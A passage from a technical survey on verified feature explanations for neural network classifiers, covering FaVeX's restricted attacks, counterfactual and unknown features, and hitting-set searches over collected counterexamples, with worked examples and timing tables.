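The restricted search can miss a counterexample if the earlier features would have to move somewhere else. Suppose the margin is

m(x) = 0.3 + 0.2x₁ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

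and the original input is (0.5, 0), with both features between 0 and 1. When only feature 1 is free, the lowest margin is at x₁ = 0. Holding it there makes the margin 0.3 for every value of x₂, so the restricted search fails. But (1, 1) has a margin of −0.5. Ordinary PGD finds this counterexample from half of all random starts. If both searches miss it, the verifier continues with branch and bound, so the explanation is still correct.

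Unlike the FAME results, the FaVeX experiments measure the effect of the attack separately. The table gives the average seconds per image on networks with two layers of 50 ReLUs, as De Palma and colleagues added each technique:

| Method | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 243 | 688 | 468 |
| Binary search | 146 | 477 | 198 |
| + reuse of the verifier's earlier splits | – | 275 | 111 |
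| + restricted attack | 58 | 55 | 25 |
| + switch to single features after the first one fails | 48 | 30 | 14 |

The restricted attack made the computation 2.5 times faster on MNIST, 5.0 times on GTSRB and 4.4 times on CIFAR-10. The average explanation size differed by at most 0.03 features between methods. One would expect this from an attack that only reduces the verifier's work.

### Invariant, counterfactual and unknown features

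On larger networks, a standard explanation can contain many features for which the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm on CNN-3, a convolutional network with about 25,000 ReLUs, and limited each test to 60 seconds. Explanations for MNIST images contained 247.8 pixels on average, and the verifier had run out of time on every one of those pixels.

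FaVeX can therefore compute another kind of explanation, which divides the features into three groups:

- Invariant features, which the verifier has proved can all be free together.
- Unknown features, for which the verifier ran out of time. They remain free in later tests.
- Counterfactual features, for which the verifier found a counterexample with the invariant features, the unknown features and the tested feature free.

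The explanation consists of the unknown and counterfactual features. This set is sufficient because the verifier has proved that the rest can be free. Unlike the standard method, this method keeps a feature free during later tests after the verifier runs out of time on it.

| Network and dataset | Standard explanation | New explanation | Counterfactual | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | 247.8 features, 2,690 s | 254.7 features, 613 s | 160.3 | 94.4 |
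| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | 461.0 features, 8,984 s | 462.1 features, 1,151 s | 210.4 | 251.7 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | 452.0 features, 14,318 s | 456.7 features, 4,447 s | 207.3 | 249.3 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 730.7 features, 25,487 s | 733.3 features, 6,533 s | 467.0 | 266.3 |

None of the standard explanations contained a counterfactual feature. The samples were small, with ten images for CNN-3 and three for CNN-7, the network with about 230,000 ReLUs mentioned earlier.

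The linear classifier with 784 pixels shows how the number of counterfactual pixels found can jump from zero to hundreds. Suppose a verifier with loose bounds can prove robustness for at most 300 free pixels instead of the true limit of 333. The standard method then tests each of the other 484 pixels with only 301 pixels free. No counterexample exists and the verifier can't find a proof, so all 484 tests run out of time. The new method leaves the first 33 of these pixels free, which brings the total to 333. Each of the remaining 451 tests has a counterexample, so the method returns 33 unknown and 451 counterfactual pixels. It is also faster, because an attack can find a counterexample long before the time limit.

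On MNIST, adding the restricted attack raised the number of counterfactual features from 135 to 158 on CNN-3 and from 151 to 196 on CNN-7, and reduced the time by 30% and 41%, respectively. On CIFAR-10, it added at most about two counterfactual features and changed the time by 3% or less.

### What a counterfactual feature shows

De Palma and colleagues argue that counterfactual features are more important to the classifier's decision than unknown ones. In one of their MNIST pictures, the counterfactual pixels suggest how to turn the digit into a different one. But a feature can be counterfactual in this sense without being necessary, because the unknown features also vary during the test and may change the label on their own.

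Suppose FaVeX tests the four-feature classifier in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. It proves that feature 2 can be free, then runs out of time on feature 3, although (1, 0, 0, 1) is a counterexample. Next it frees feature 4 as well, and an attack finds (1, 0, 0, 1). FaVeX therefore labels feature 4 counterfactual, even though the counterexample doesn't change feature 4 and no minimal sufficient set contains that feature.

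Something similar happens in De Palma and colleagues' introductory example, a small network trained on breast-cancer data with nine features. The standard method proves that features 1 to 5 can be free, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and runs out of time on feature 7. It then proves that feature 8 can be free, runs out of time on feature 9 and returns {6, 7, 9}. The new method leaves feature 7 free, finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, and returns {6, 7, 8, 9} with only feature 7 marked as unknown.

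Feature 8 is counterfactual here, but {6, 7, 9} is a sufficient set without it, so feature 8 is not necessary, either absolutely or relative to features 1 to 5. Together, the two runs prove that feature 7 is necessary relative to features 1 to 5 and 8, because freeing those features allows no counterexample, but freeing feature 7 as well does. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless describe feature 7 as less important than feature 8.

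A counterexample for feature i proves that every sufficient set that leaves the invariant features free must contain feature i or at least one unknown feature. With 94 unknown pixels, as on CNN-3, we learn little from this about any particular pixel. If there were no unknown features yet when FaVeX tested feature i, then feature i is necessary relative to the invariant features found by then, as is the case for feature 6 in the breast-cancer example.

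After finding a counterexample for feature i, the program can check for some misleading cases by returning that feature to its original value and running the network once more. If the label is still wrong, changing the invariant and unknown features is enough to change the label without feature i. If the original label comes back, this counterexample depends on feature i, but another may exist that doesn't. To show that feature i is necessary relative to the invariant and unknown features, a verifier would have to prove that changing only those features can't produce a counterexample, which is the proof it couldn't complete.

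The order of the tests also affects which features are unknown and which are counterfactual. In the linear classifier, all the pixels have weights of the same size, so which 33 are unknown depends only on when the program tests them. De Palma and colleagues found an effect of order on CNN-3 with CIFAR-10. Their own order gave explanations of 462 features, 210 of them counterfactual, while the VeriX+ order gave 469, with 262 counterfactual.

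### Explanations from collected counterexamples

Attacks can also supply counterexamples for a search based on hitting sets. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues used this approach in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) to explain how neural networks classify reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Their features are words, which the network represents as lists of numbers. The perturbation set lets each free word's numbers vary by a limited amount, or within the smallest box that contains the lists for a chosen number of similar words.

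The program collects counterexamples, picks the smallest set of features that includes at least one changed feature from each, and uses a verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If the verifier returns another counterexample, the program adds it to the collection and repeats the search. If the verifier proves sufficiency, no smaller sufficient set exists, because every sufficient set must include at least one changed feature from each counterexample. Users can also give each feature, such as a word, a weight and look for the set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest set.

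La Malfa and colleagues found that this search was often hard to complete when the perturbation set was large. They improved it by adding batches of sparse attacks, which change only a few words. On the three-feature classifier, the sparse counterexamples (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) show that an explanation must contain feature 1 and either feature 2 or feature 3. The program can then propose {1, 2}, and one call to the verifier proves it sufficient. If every counterexample instead changes all the free features, the search may need five calls. FGSM usually changes every feature it can, so it would be a poor source of counterexamples here.

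The result can still be uninformative. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest sufficient set already contains every word at ε = 0.1. Each word, even "of", is therefore absolutely necessary, since otherwise the remaining nine would form a smaller sufficient set.

La Malfa and colleagues also use explanations to detect bias. They call a decision biased if changing only certain protected words, such as a film director's name, can change the label. An attack restricted to those words proves bias if it changes the label, but a failed attack doesn't rule bias out.

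Counterexamples also give a lower bound on the size of an explanation. If several counterexamples change sets of features that don't overlap, any sufficient set needs at least one feature from each. In the three-feature example, {1} and {2, 3} don't overlap, so every sufficient set has at least two features. Bassan and Katz (2023) also derived bounds on explanation size, and looked for several counterexamples at once to speed up the search. Boumazouza and colleagues describe this method as much slower than VeriX+.

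Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proposed self-explaining networks, which learn to output a small sufficient set of features along with the label. Boumazouza and colleagues cite this work as another way to reduce the computation that explanations require. An attack can test such a set by changing the other features while the set stays fixed, but confirming that the set is sufficient still requires a verifier.
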